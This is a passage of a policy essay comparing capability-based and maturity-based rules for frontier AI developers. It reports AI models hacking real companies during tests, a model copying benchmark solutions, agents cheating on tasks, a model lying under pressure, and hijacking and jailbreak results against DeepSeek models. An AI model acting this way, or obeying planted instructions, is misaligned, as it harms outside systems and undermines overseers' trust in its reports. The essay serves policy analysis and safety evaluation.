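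Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. Dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and a spending trigger would then miss the developers of those models. A second set of entity-based rules might cover these companies if their number were manageable, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They recommend investing heavily in making society's essential systems more resilient, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate AI behind the frontier.

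Their case is strong for the companies it covers. They explain why a law should apply to a company's hiring and security as well as its models, and they don't assume that small developers are harmless. But they concede that their trigger would miss cases like the forty-person firm with a system that can break into other people's software.

### The dispute over a 10²⁵ FLOP line

These choices became the subject of public argument in October 2026, when CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft law. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)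 says that independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess frontier developers, which could pay for the assessments themselves.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, attacked the draft the next day in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November, he argued that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the proposed threshold about a hundred times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train the leading models.

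Anthropic had published the ideas behind the draft four months earlier, and they include a second condition that Sacks's objection leaves out. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes to cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, repeats that the rules should apply "only" to such developers. A company spokesperson said the draft bill represented the framework's proposals. If the bill has the same scope as the framework, a startup with $50 million in annual revenue and less than $1 billion in annual AI research spending would be exempt however much compute it used.

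Anthropic's most detailed response to critics of the draft did not settle the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language and dealt at length with state laws, the power to block models, and how much harm should count as catastrophic. Anthropic had already answered the broader charge that it wanted rules its smaller competitors could not afford. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, reports that in August Amodei pointed to the exemptions for smaller companies. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of revenue. WIRED wrote that a handful of promising startups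 might soon meet it, since a competitive model now requires billions of dollars.

Anthropic seems to be right on the immediate point, because a company with $500 million in AI revenue is not a small business. Sacks has a better case about the long run. At the prices assumed above, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which many established software companies could easily spend. If most of their products come to include AI, their "AI-derived revenue" could pass $500 million too, and the law would cover them even if their models were far behind the frontier. To limit this, the framework adjusts the revenue line for inflation and has an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

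Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that it would override the California, New York and Illinois laws and leave Congress as the only route to stronger rules. That would be a particular problem for a compute threshold, which becomes outdated as training methods improve. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a capability threshold might make sense later.

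### Four developers under each rule

To compare the rules, suppose four developers each offer a general-purpose model to the public in all of these places. The first is a market leader. The second is a well-funded startup with few customers. The third is the forty-person firm, which has found a cheap way to build a highly capable system. The fourth is an old retail group that has a careful compliance department and has trained a mediocre model for its shopping assistant.

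| | Market leader | Funded startup | Forty-person firm | Retail group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Annual revenue | $10 billion, all from AI | $50 million, all from AI | $5 million, all from AI | $20 billion, of which $20 million from AI |
| Annual AI research spending | $8 billion | $400 million | $30 million | $600 million |
| System | Highly capable | Highly capable | Highly capable | Less capable |
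| Processes | More mature | Less mature | Less mature | More mature |
| California's SB 53 | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | Not covered | Heavier duties |
| New York and Illinois: duties for the largest developers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Not presumed, but the Commission could designate it | Presumed systemic risk |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
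| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A capability threshold | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Every rule covers the market leader. The rules differ most in how they treat the startup with a highly capable system and weak processes. The EU treats it like the leader, California imposes lighter duties on it, and a research spending threshold of $1 billion exempts it entirely.

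California's SB 53 puts the heavier duties on the retail group because it counts all of a company's revenue, including grocery sales. Anthropic's framework would exempt the group because it counts only revenue from AI. In this case the framework matches duties to danger better than SB 53 does, but it would also exempt the startup.

Only a capability threshold automatically covers the forty-person firm. Nothing else in the table depends on the row about processes, so every entry below it would stay the same even if the market leader dismissed its whole safety team and the startup built an excellent one.

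### Revenue and the ability to pay

A revenue threshold addresses the worry that fixed compliance costs hurt small companies most. But revenue is a rough measure of what a company can afford, because AI developers often rely on investors' money. At the assumed prices, the startup's training compute alone cost about $278 million, more than five times its annual revenue. A company that can pay for that can also pay for safety tests. Research spending would be a better measure of the startup's means, so the research-spending half of Anthropic's money condition makes sense, although its $1 billion threshold is too high to cover this startup.

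Revenue triggers also take effect late. SB 53's threshold is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that earned $80 million last year and will earn $900 million this year has the lighter duties until January, even if hundreds of millions of people already use its model.

Revenue is a poor measure of maturity on both sides of the legal threshold. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, so xAI falls in the heavier tier even though outside experts gave its safety practices a failing grade. That is a good result, but it happens because the parent company is rich. Two developers with $50 million in revenue, one disciplined and the other chaotic, would both fall in the lighter tier without the state checking how either was run.

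SB 53's tiers therefore have similar effects to the maturity-scaled design, although they don't measure maturity. They require less of companies that are likely to have fewer staff and procedures, and more as those companies grow. One advantage is that companies have less incentive to stay in a lower tier, since few would give up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue to avoid writing a safety framework, whereas a company can easily leave its processes undocumented. The tiers share the maturity-scaled design's weakness that a small developer has lighter duties, or none, even when its system is highly capable.

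### Capability that takes little compute

Compute tracks capability better than revenue does, and for several years it was a fairly good guide. It became less reliable at about the time of the SB 1047 veto. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that OpenAI's next major release after the veto was o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, yet it could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and programming. A threshold at that level would have exempted it while covering larger models that were worse at both, and programming skill is what matters for hacking.

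A training-compute threshold also doesn't count the extra computing time that a reasoning model uses after training to improve its answers. A developer could run a hundred small, exempt models together on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no good reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model.

Even counting training compute takes judgment. Suppose a developer abandons one training run after 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses 3 × 10²⁵ to generate training data with another model, and then trains the final model with 9 × 10²⁵. California's SB 53 applies if everything counts, for a total of 1.4 × 10²⁶, but not if only the final run does. The law settles part of this by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a company near the threshold would still have good reason to choose whichever count keeps it below. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what should happen when a covered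 model discovers a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to build a successor below the threshold. As AI does more AI research, the successor may well be more dangerous than the original.

If training efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match one of today's 10²⁷ FLOP models with 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over four years. This weakens Sacks's complaint that a 10²⁵ threshold is far too low. It looks low compared with the compute used for today's leading models, but at that rate a 10²⁷ threshold would fail to cover new models of equal capability within a year.

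Adding a revenue or spending condition cannot close the gap, because developers would then have to meet both conditions and the law would cover fewer companies than a compute threshold alone. Lowering the compute threshold would help, but it would have to fall below 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $11 million of computing at the assumed prices, to reach the forty-person firm. The law would then cover many companies whose models could not hurt anyone, and the threshold would have to fall again as soon as somebody found a cheaper method.

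## How less mature organizations come to hold highly capable systems

The forty-person firm with a cheap and powerful model is hypothetical, but most of what it would need already exists. A company can train a model cheaply, teach it with a stronger model's answers, start from weights someone else has published, steal weights, or raise money faster than it can build procedures. Many companies combine several of these routes. Any of them can leave a company with a powerful model but without the testers, security staff and working habits that a large developer has usually built up around one of similar ability.

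### Cheaper training

In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised much of the AI industry with R1, a reasoning model built on its V3 model. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. At the prices assumed earlier, that buys about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European Union's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that DeepSeek's latest models at the time also fell outside California's definition.

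DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers computing for the training itself and leaves out earlier research and experiments. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls the figure misleading because it also omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek extracted from American models. A newcomer with $5.6 million could not simply have done the same.

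However, newcomers can learn from methods that others have published. Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, as saying that many Chinese companies needed only six months to get close to the best of them. Some started only after DeepSeek's success. By June 2026, *Red Lines* (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

Caputo (2025) similarly predicted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that if progress came to depend on techniques other than pretraining, many more companies would produce frontier models, and regulators could no longer rely on knowing who they all were. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and for years only a few companies could afford to do more of it than their rivals.

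### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects its answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train an existing Alibaba model. Distillation transfers some of the teacher's skill to the student without giving the student's developer the monitoring that surrounds the teacher.

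Companies have done this on a far larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lambert broke down the figures in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and Moonshot for 3.4 million. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. A comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped train, had 20 billion. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total, were too few to have much effect on its next model.

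In September, the US agencies also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that distillation was "the critical core" of model development at all six companies. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones.

Some dispute the claim that Chinese AI developers owe most of their progress to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's answers give the model trained on them a good start in reasoning, but denies that they drive most Chinese progress.

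Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* why the effect of distillation may be shrinking. Copied answers are most useful early in post-training, when a model first learns how to approach a kind of problem. Much of the remaining improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert also doubts that Anthropic's Fable 5 had any effect on Moonshot's Kimi K3, because the dates are too close together. But the agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train K3.

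The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a clearer problem with dates. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025, about eight months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 still falls outside the period they give. The error does not refute the general accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the details.

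The number of exchanges also measures only how much a company copied. Measuring how much the copying helped would require training the same model with and without the copied answers. Without that comparison, the skeptics' explanation seems at least as plausible as the agencies'. If the skeptics are right that Chinese developers could have made most of this progress anyway, blocking their access to American models would not keep newcomers from building highly capable systems.

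### Building on published weights

A company can skip most of the training by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run and modify. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far these models trail closed ones at hacking. The testers gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched closed models released just under seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

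Running an open-weight model is cheap. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both solved every time. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the model's refusals, and the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

Further training can then improve the published model. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and announced it only two months later. Z.ai was working on its own model, but any company with enough skill and computing power could have started from the published one. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers were also building products on Chinese models.

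Open models still trail well behind the leading US models on the hardest hacking tasks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's counterpart to the British institute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the leading US models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, the leading US models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 20, while neither Chinese model achieved it on any.

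If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, a model with Astra's hacking ability would become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. UK AISI warns against such forecasts because its results do not show whether open models will reproduce the big jump that closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 had trouble with the hardest attacks, which suggests that open models had not made that jump by July.

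### Leaks and theft

Somebody who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once. Much less public information is available about this route than about the others, and the best-known cases are leaks rather than break-ins. In early 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were on a public forum. A year later, an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Someone with permission to hold the weights seems to have been responsible both times, so a developer has to keep track of its partners as well as its own staff.

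Once a model is stolen, its developer's maturity no longer protects anyone from the stolen copy. The developer may have tested the model thoroughly, trained it to refuse dangerous requests and monitored its users closely, but a thief could ignore these safeguards.

### Money that grows faster than procedures

Z.ai also shows how fast a developer's resources can grow. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the company earned $105 million in 2025 and had doubled its revenue every year since 2022. Its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion by mid-July. Software organizations needed about two years to move up one maturity level. A company that doubles its revenue every year quadruples it in that time, and most of its staff may have joined during those two years.

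A fast-growing company's procedures are likely to lag behind its money, but fast growth does not prove that they do. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to attack or safeguards, though the company may have run such tests and kept them private. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August because of the cybersecurity risk, so it very likely had some way of recognizing a dangerous model.

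### What a capability threshold asks of an organization

However it acquired a highly capable system, a developer would need several kinds of people to apply a capability threshold properly, including specialists in the feared harm. These specialists can describe how the harm might happen and choose tests that would show whether a model makes it easier. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes three kinds of assessment, each more demanding than the last.

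The simplest way to assess a new model is to compare it with one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology questions, for instance, it probably adds no biological risk. A developer can make this comparison quickly with standard tests, and it is usually enough for models behind the frontier. It could also be the first screen under a capability rule, because most small firms would need no further assessment.

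A model that fails the comparison needs a harder test. Experts identify a bottleneck, such as laboratory skill, and check whether the model would remove it. If the result is still unclear, the developer can simulate much of a real attack. It might ask two groups of beginners to carry out a harmless version of the laboratory work, give only one group the model, and compare how many succeed. Such a trial requires volunteers, a laboratory and expert supervisors, and takes weeks or months.

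Computing is a small part of the cost of testing, at least for hacking tests. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at its 32-step attack costs about $85 with an Anthropic model, or $850 for ten. But experts first had to build a simulated company network of about twenty computers. A small firm can easily pay for the attempts but would have much more trouble building the network.

Elicitation takes a different skill, because a model's score depends on how testers use the model. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 in mathematics were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had written for the purpose. UK AISI says its testing probably underestimated open models slightly because it did not tune its methods to them. A firm that tries a few standard questions may miss a lot of what a model can do, since even government institutes miss some of it.

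The Frontier Model Forum also advises keeping the people who assess a model separate from those who develop it. This may be difficult in a firm with forty employees, where the engineer who trained the model may well be the best judge of its hacking ability.

Protecting the weights is a job for security specialists. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for an easy target, and level 3 criminal gangs and company insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations, mostly states, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. A small developer can rent well-guarded computers from a cloud company, which helps against outside attackers, but it still has to decide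 which of its employees may copy the weights and notice when one does.

Incident response also requires preparation. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers through security emergencies, says an organization should have a catalog of every account and key its AI systems use, a map of where their data goes, a description of how they fail, and a plan for deciding what it can shut off without breaking everything else. Teams that respond well, in his words, "did the governance work when it was boring." Some of the work after an incident is legal. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government authority, so someone at the organization has to know which authority that is and what it requires in a report.

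Finally, someone must be able to halt a release, and large developers are often vague about who. In SaferAI's study, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. A small firm has one advantage, because its founder can stop a release quickly without convening a committee, but the founder is also likely to lose the most money by doing so.

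If the forty-person firm gave two people to each of these five jobs, a quarter of its staff would be working on safety. It could hire outsiders for much of the testing and security, but it would have to make the decision to stop itself.

### DeepSeek and the limits of test results

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek provide some of the most detailed public evidence about the safeguards of a relatively new developer. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

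Some of the tests measured hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and handed over login details. Ticong (2025) adds in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

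Others measured jailbreaking. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so its results leave out any filters that the company adds to its own service. That is reasonable for open-weight models, which anyone can run without those filters. The political context is a stronger reason for caution, because CAISI did the work under a presidential plan to assess "adversary" AI, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results as proof that American AI dominates. Still, bias alone seems unlikely to explain a gap between 8% and 94%.

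These numbers describe models, but a regulator interested in maturity would want to know about the company. DeepSeek might never have tested for hijacking, or it might have found the weakness and released the model anyway. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) offer better evidence about the company in *Security Stress Test*. They got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, in 98–100% of attempts in every area they tried, including weapons and cyberattacks. A jailbreak published for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. A company that tracked known attacks and checked each new model against them would probably have caught this one.

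Little else about DeepSeek's processes is public. It was not among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI scored. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese institute, tested fifteen models from three companies, including two of DeepSeek's, but most of the results it reports are anonymous, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out. DeepSeek's own benchmark scores put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, whereas CAISI (2026) found a gap of about eight months using tests it had chosen in advance. Companies everywhere like to publish their best results, so the difference is weak evidence about DeepSeek's maturity.

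DeepSeek's weak safeguards are also poor evidence about Chinese developers as a group. When CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, none succeeded. The model also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused to help build working exploits when nobody stated a malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. An official who judged Z.ai by DeepSeek's record or by its nationality would have underestimated its resistance to hijacking.

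### xAI's promises and its releases

Outsiders can compare xAI's written safety commitments with what it did. In February 2025 the company published a draft safety framework and said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline in May. In July it released Grok 4 without the promised model card. It published the card and the finished framework in August, after the public had been using the model for weeks.

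xAI released its model before meeting its written commitments, much as a level 1 software project cuts its testing when the delivery date approaches. This is better evidence about maturity than a poor test result, because maturity depends largely on whether an organization does what its documents describe.

xAI's finished framework shows that a company can also follow its process and achieve little. Under the framework, xAI would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure about things it has elsewhere shown it believes. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases, according to its model card, so it passed. An appraiser checking for a defined threshold, a measurement and a recorded result would have found all three.

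### Break-ins by established developers' models

Most of the AI accidents that became public in 2026 involved the companies with the most developed safety processes, which suggests that maturity does not reliably predict safety. One was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed four others between July 30 and September 9, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

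Anthropic blamed both the setup and the models. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar failures elsewhere.

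The models got out during tests for dangerous abilities, and running such tests is one of the practices that make these companies look mature. Keeping a test network off the internet is not an advanced technique, and Anthropic knew how to do it. Girard (2026), in *Agents*, notes that Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer had publicly explained the technical fix nine days before the company disclosed its first incidents. The UK institute had published measurements of the underlying ability in April. Anyone appraising Anthropic's maturity by whether it understood the danger would rightly have concluded that it did.

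However, incident counts are a poor measure of which developers are safer. The largest companies run the most capable models through the most hacking tests, so they have more chances to fail, and they have staff who notice when something goes wrong. The forty-person firm might report no incidents because it had none or because nobody was looking. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also left its test environment that summer, using its internet access to download the benchmark's official files and copy the solution. It didn't have to break into anything because, as Girard observes, the access was already open.

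Another case reflects worse on OpenAI's procedures. In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." The delay of about three months suggests that OpenAI did not have a well-rehearsed plan for whom to notify after an incident, even though its safety policy had ranked second of twelve in SaferAI's study.

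### Cheating rates within and between companies

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a more systematic comparison. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios. The table lists some of its results alongside SaferAI's scores for the same developers' safety frameworks.

| Model | Developer | Developer's framework score (SaferAI) | Runs in which the model cheated (Gray Swan) |
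|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 33% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 34% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 20% | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 16% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 20% | 62.8% |

Without the last row, the table would look like good evidence that maturity matters. The two developers with the highest scores have the models that cheat least, Google comes next, and xAI is far behind. However, four developers are too few to establish a pattern, and SaferAI scored policies that were already more than a year old when these models appeared.

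The last row doesn't fit the pattern. Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but their cheating rates differ by 54.8 percentage points, more than the 50.1 points between OpenAI's model and xAI's. Any single rating of Google would therefore be badly misleading about at least one of them. Flash models are Google's smaller, faster ones, and the company may have done less safety work on this one or used an older training method. Software appraisers had the same problem with the divisions of large companies.

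Capability does not predict cheating in this table either. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models OpenAI has rated Critical for hacking, cheats least. Its capability matters more for what could happen in the rare cases when it misbehaves. It cheated in 0.8% of runs, which would be about 8,000 in a million if ordinary work gave it as many chances to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios did.

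## Which design fails worse when a less mature organization builds a highly capable system

Either design could leave the public with little protection from the forty-person firm's system. The firm would have far fewer obligations under maturity-scaled duties than under capability-triggered ones, but the latter would apply only if somebody noticed what the system could do. Which design does worse depends mostly on how likely somebody is to notice and whether the firm then has to stop.

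### How maturity-scaled duties fail

The harm a system can do depends on its abilities and its exposure, including who can reach it, how many people use it and what other systems it can access. Safeguards prevent some of that harm, but if obligations scale with maturity, the developers that are worst at providing safeguards are required to provide the fewest.

Suppose a less mature developer must provide 30% of the full set of safeguards and delivers 30% of those. The public then gets 9% of the full protection. If a more mature developer must provide 90% and delivers 90% of those, the public gets 81%. The less mature developer's requirement and delivery rate are each a third of the more mature developer's, so the public gets a ninth of the protection.

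Defenders of the design could answer that a good short list would contain the safeguards that matter most and are easiest to apply. The worked example below allows for that possibility.

### Whether a developer can owe what it cannot do

Defenders can also appeal to the philosophical principle "ought implies can", which holds that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. On this view, if the forty-person firm cannot make its system safe, it has no duty to do so, and a law that imposes one merely punishes the firm for being small.

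The principle is plausible, but the firm's duty is to protect the system or not run it, and the firm can always choose not to run it, just as a café without a refrigerator can sell food that doesn't need one. If the firm cannot make its system safe, that is a reason not to build it.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models are behind the frontier. Under it, a developer that cannot rule out a hazardous ability in its model must put the required safeguards in place, or halt development and deployment until it can.

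Stopping could bankrupt the firm, but "ought implies can" doesn't excuse anyone from a duty that is merely expensive. The firm would have to argue that the cost is out of proportion to the danger, which is hard to do for a system that can break into hospital networks.

The principle has more force when the firm doesn't know that its system is dangerous. A firm that cannot recognize a dangerous system cannot deliberately obey a rule to stop if its system is dangerous. The solution is to require things the firm can do, such as running cheap tests and showing the results to an outsider.

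METR's template takes this approach. A developer may use the lighter measures only while its models score below fixed limits on every listed benchmark of general ability and on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The models must also have no special training on chemical or biological data. The template leaves the limits blank but gives reference scores. On one biology test, for example, experts averaged 38.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20%. A developer that chose a limit of 15% would have to begin full assessments long before its model matched an expert. The developer would also discuss its scores with an outside auditor every three to six months. A firm with no weapons specialists could do all of this.

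### How capability-triggered duties fail

Suppose the forty-person firm doesn't follow such a template. It tests its model on some standard hacking questions, gets mediocre results and concludes that the model is below the threshold. None of the heavy duties then apply, and the regulator receives the same report it would get from a developer whose system really was harmless. Under maturity-scaled duties, the regulator would at least know that it had required little of the firm.

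Capability tests mostly err by underestimating what a system can do. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has that ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have used it badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability, and that the worst behavior testers find is typically only a lower bound on what could happen.

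Weak testers can greatly underestimate what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain tasks for AI agents, measured ability varied much more with elicitation than with model version. A firm with weak testers could therefore underrate its new model by more than that model improved on the previous one.

How a developer responds to unclear test results also matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities. But Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. A less careful developer could take the same results as permission to release the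 model without those safeguards.

A capability trigger still depends on the developer's maturity, at least when the developer does its own testing. Outside testers can reduce this dependence, as can a rule that treats an unclear test result as a crossed threshold.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, so they can show how the parts of a rule work together but not how much harm any real system would do.

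Suppose the forty-person firm's system would do 100 units of harm without safeguards. The share of that harm prevented equals the share of the full set of safeguards that the rule requires, multiplied by the share of those required safeguards that the organization can deliver. This firm can deliver 30% of them.

Maturity-scaled duties demand 0.3 of the full set, so safeguards remove 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the harm and leave 91.

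Capability-triggered duties apply in full, but the firm notices only half the time that its system has crossed the threshold. When it does, its safeguards remove 30 of the 100 units, leaving 70. Otherwise all 100 remain, so the average is 85.

Changing the trigger has thus saved only 6 units, because the firm cannot do most of what the new rule demands.

Under a stop rule, a firm that notices the danger holds the system back because it cannot show that its safeguards work, so the harm is zero. The firm still misses the danger half the time, so the average harm is 50 units. If outside testers raise the share of dangerous systems that somebody notices to 90%, the average falls to 10. If independent inspectors also visit the firm and stop it in 60% of the cases that the testers missed, where a powerful model is unguarded, the average falls to 4.

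| Rule | Average harm left |
|---|---|
| No duties | 100 |
| Maturity-scaled duties | 91 |
| Capability-triggered duties, self-tested, no stop rule | 85 |
| The same with outside testing | 73 |
| Capability-triggered duties, self-tested, with a stop rule | 50 |
| The same with outside testing | 10 |
| The same with outside testing and an independent check of the organization | 4 |

From a baseline of 85 units of harm, outside testing alone prevents 12 and a stop rule alone prevents 35. Together they prevent 75. The combined effect is larger than the sum because noticing a dangerous system prevents only 30 units of harm if the firm proceeds with its weak safeguards, but all 100 if the firm stops.

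Detection and the stop rule therefore matter more than the choice of trigger. A maturity-scaled rule would also leave 10 if its short list of duties for beginners required outside testing before release and a halt when the testers found a dangerous ability. But that list would contain a capability trigger, so its success would be a poor argument for scaling duties with maturity.

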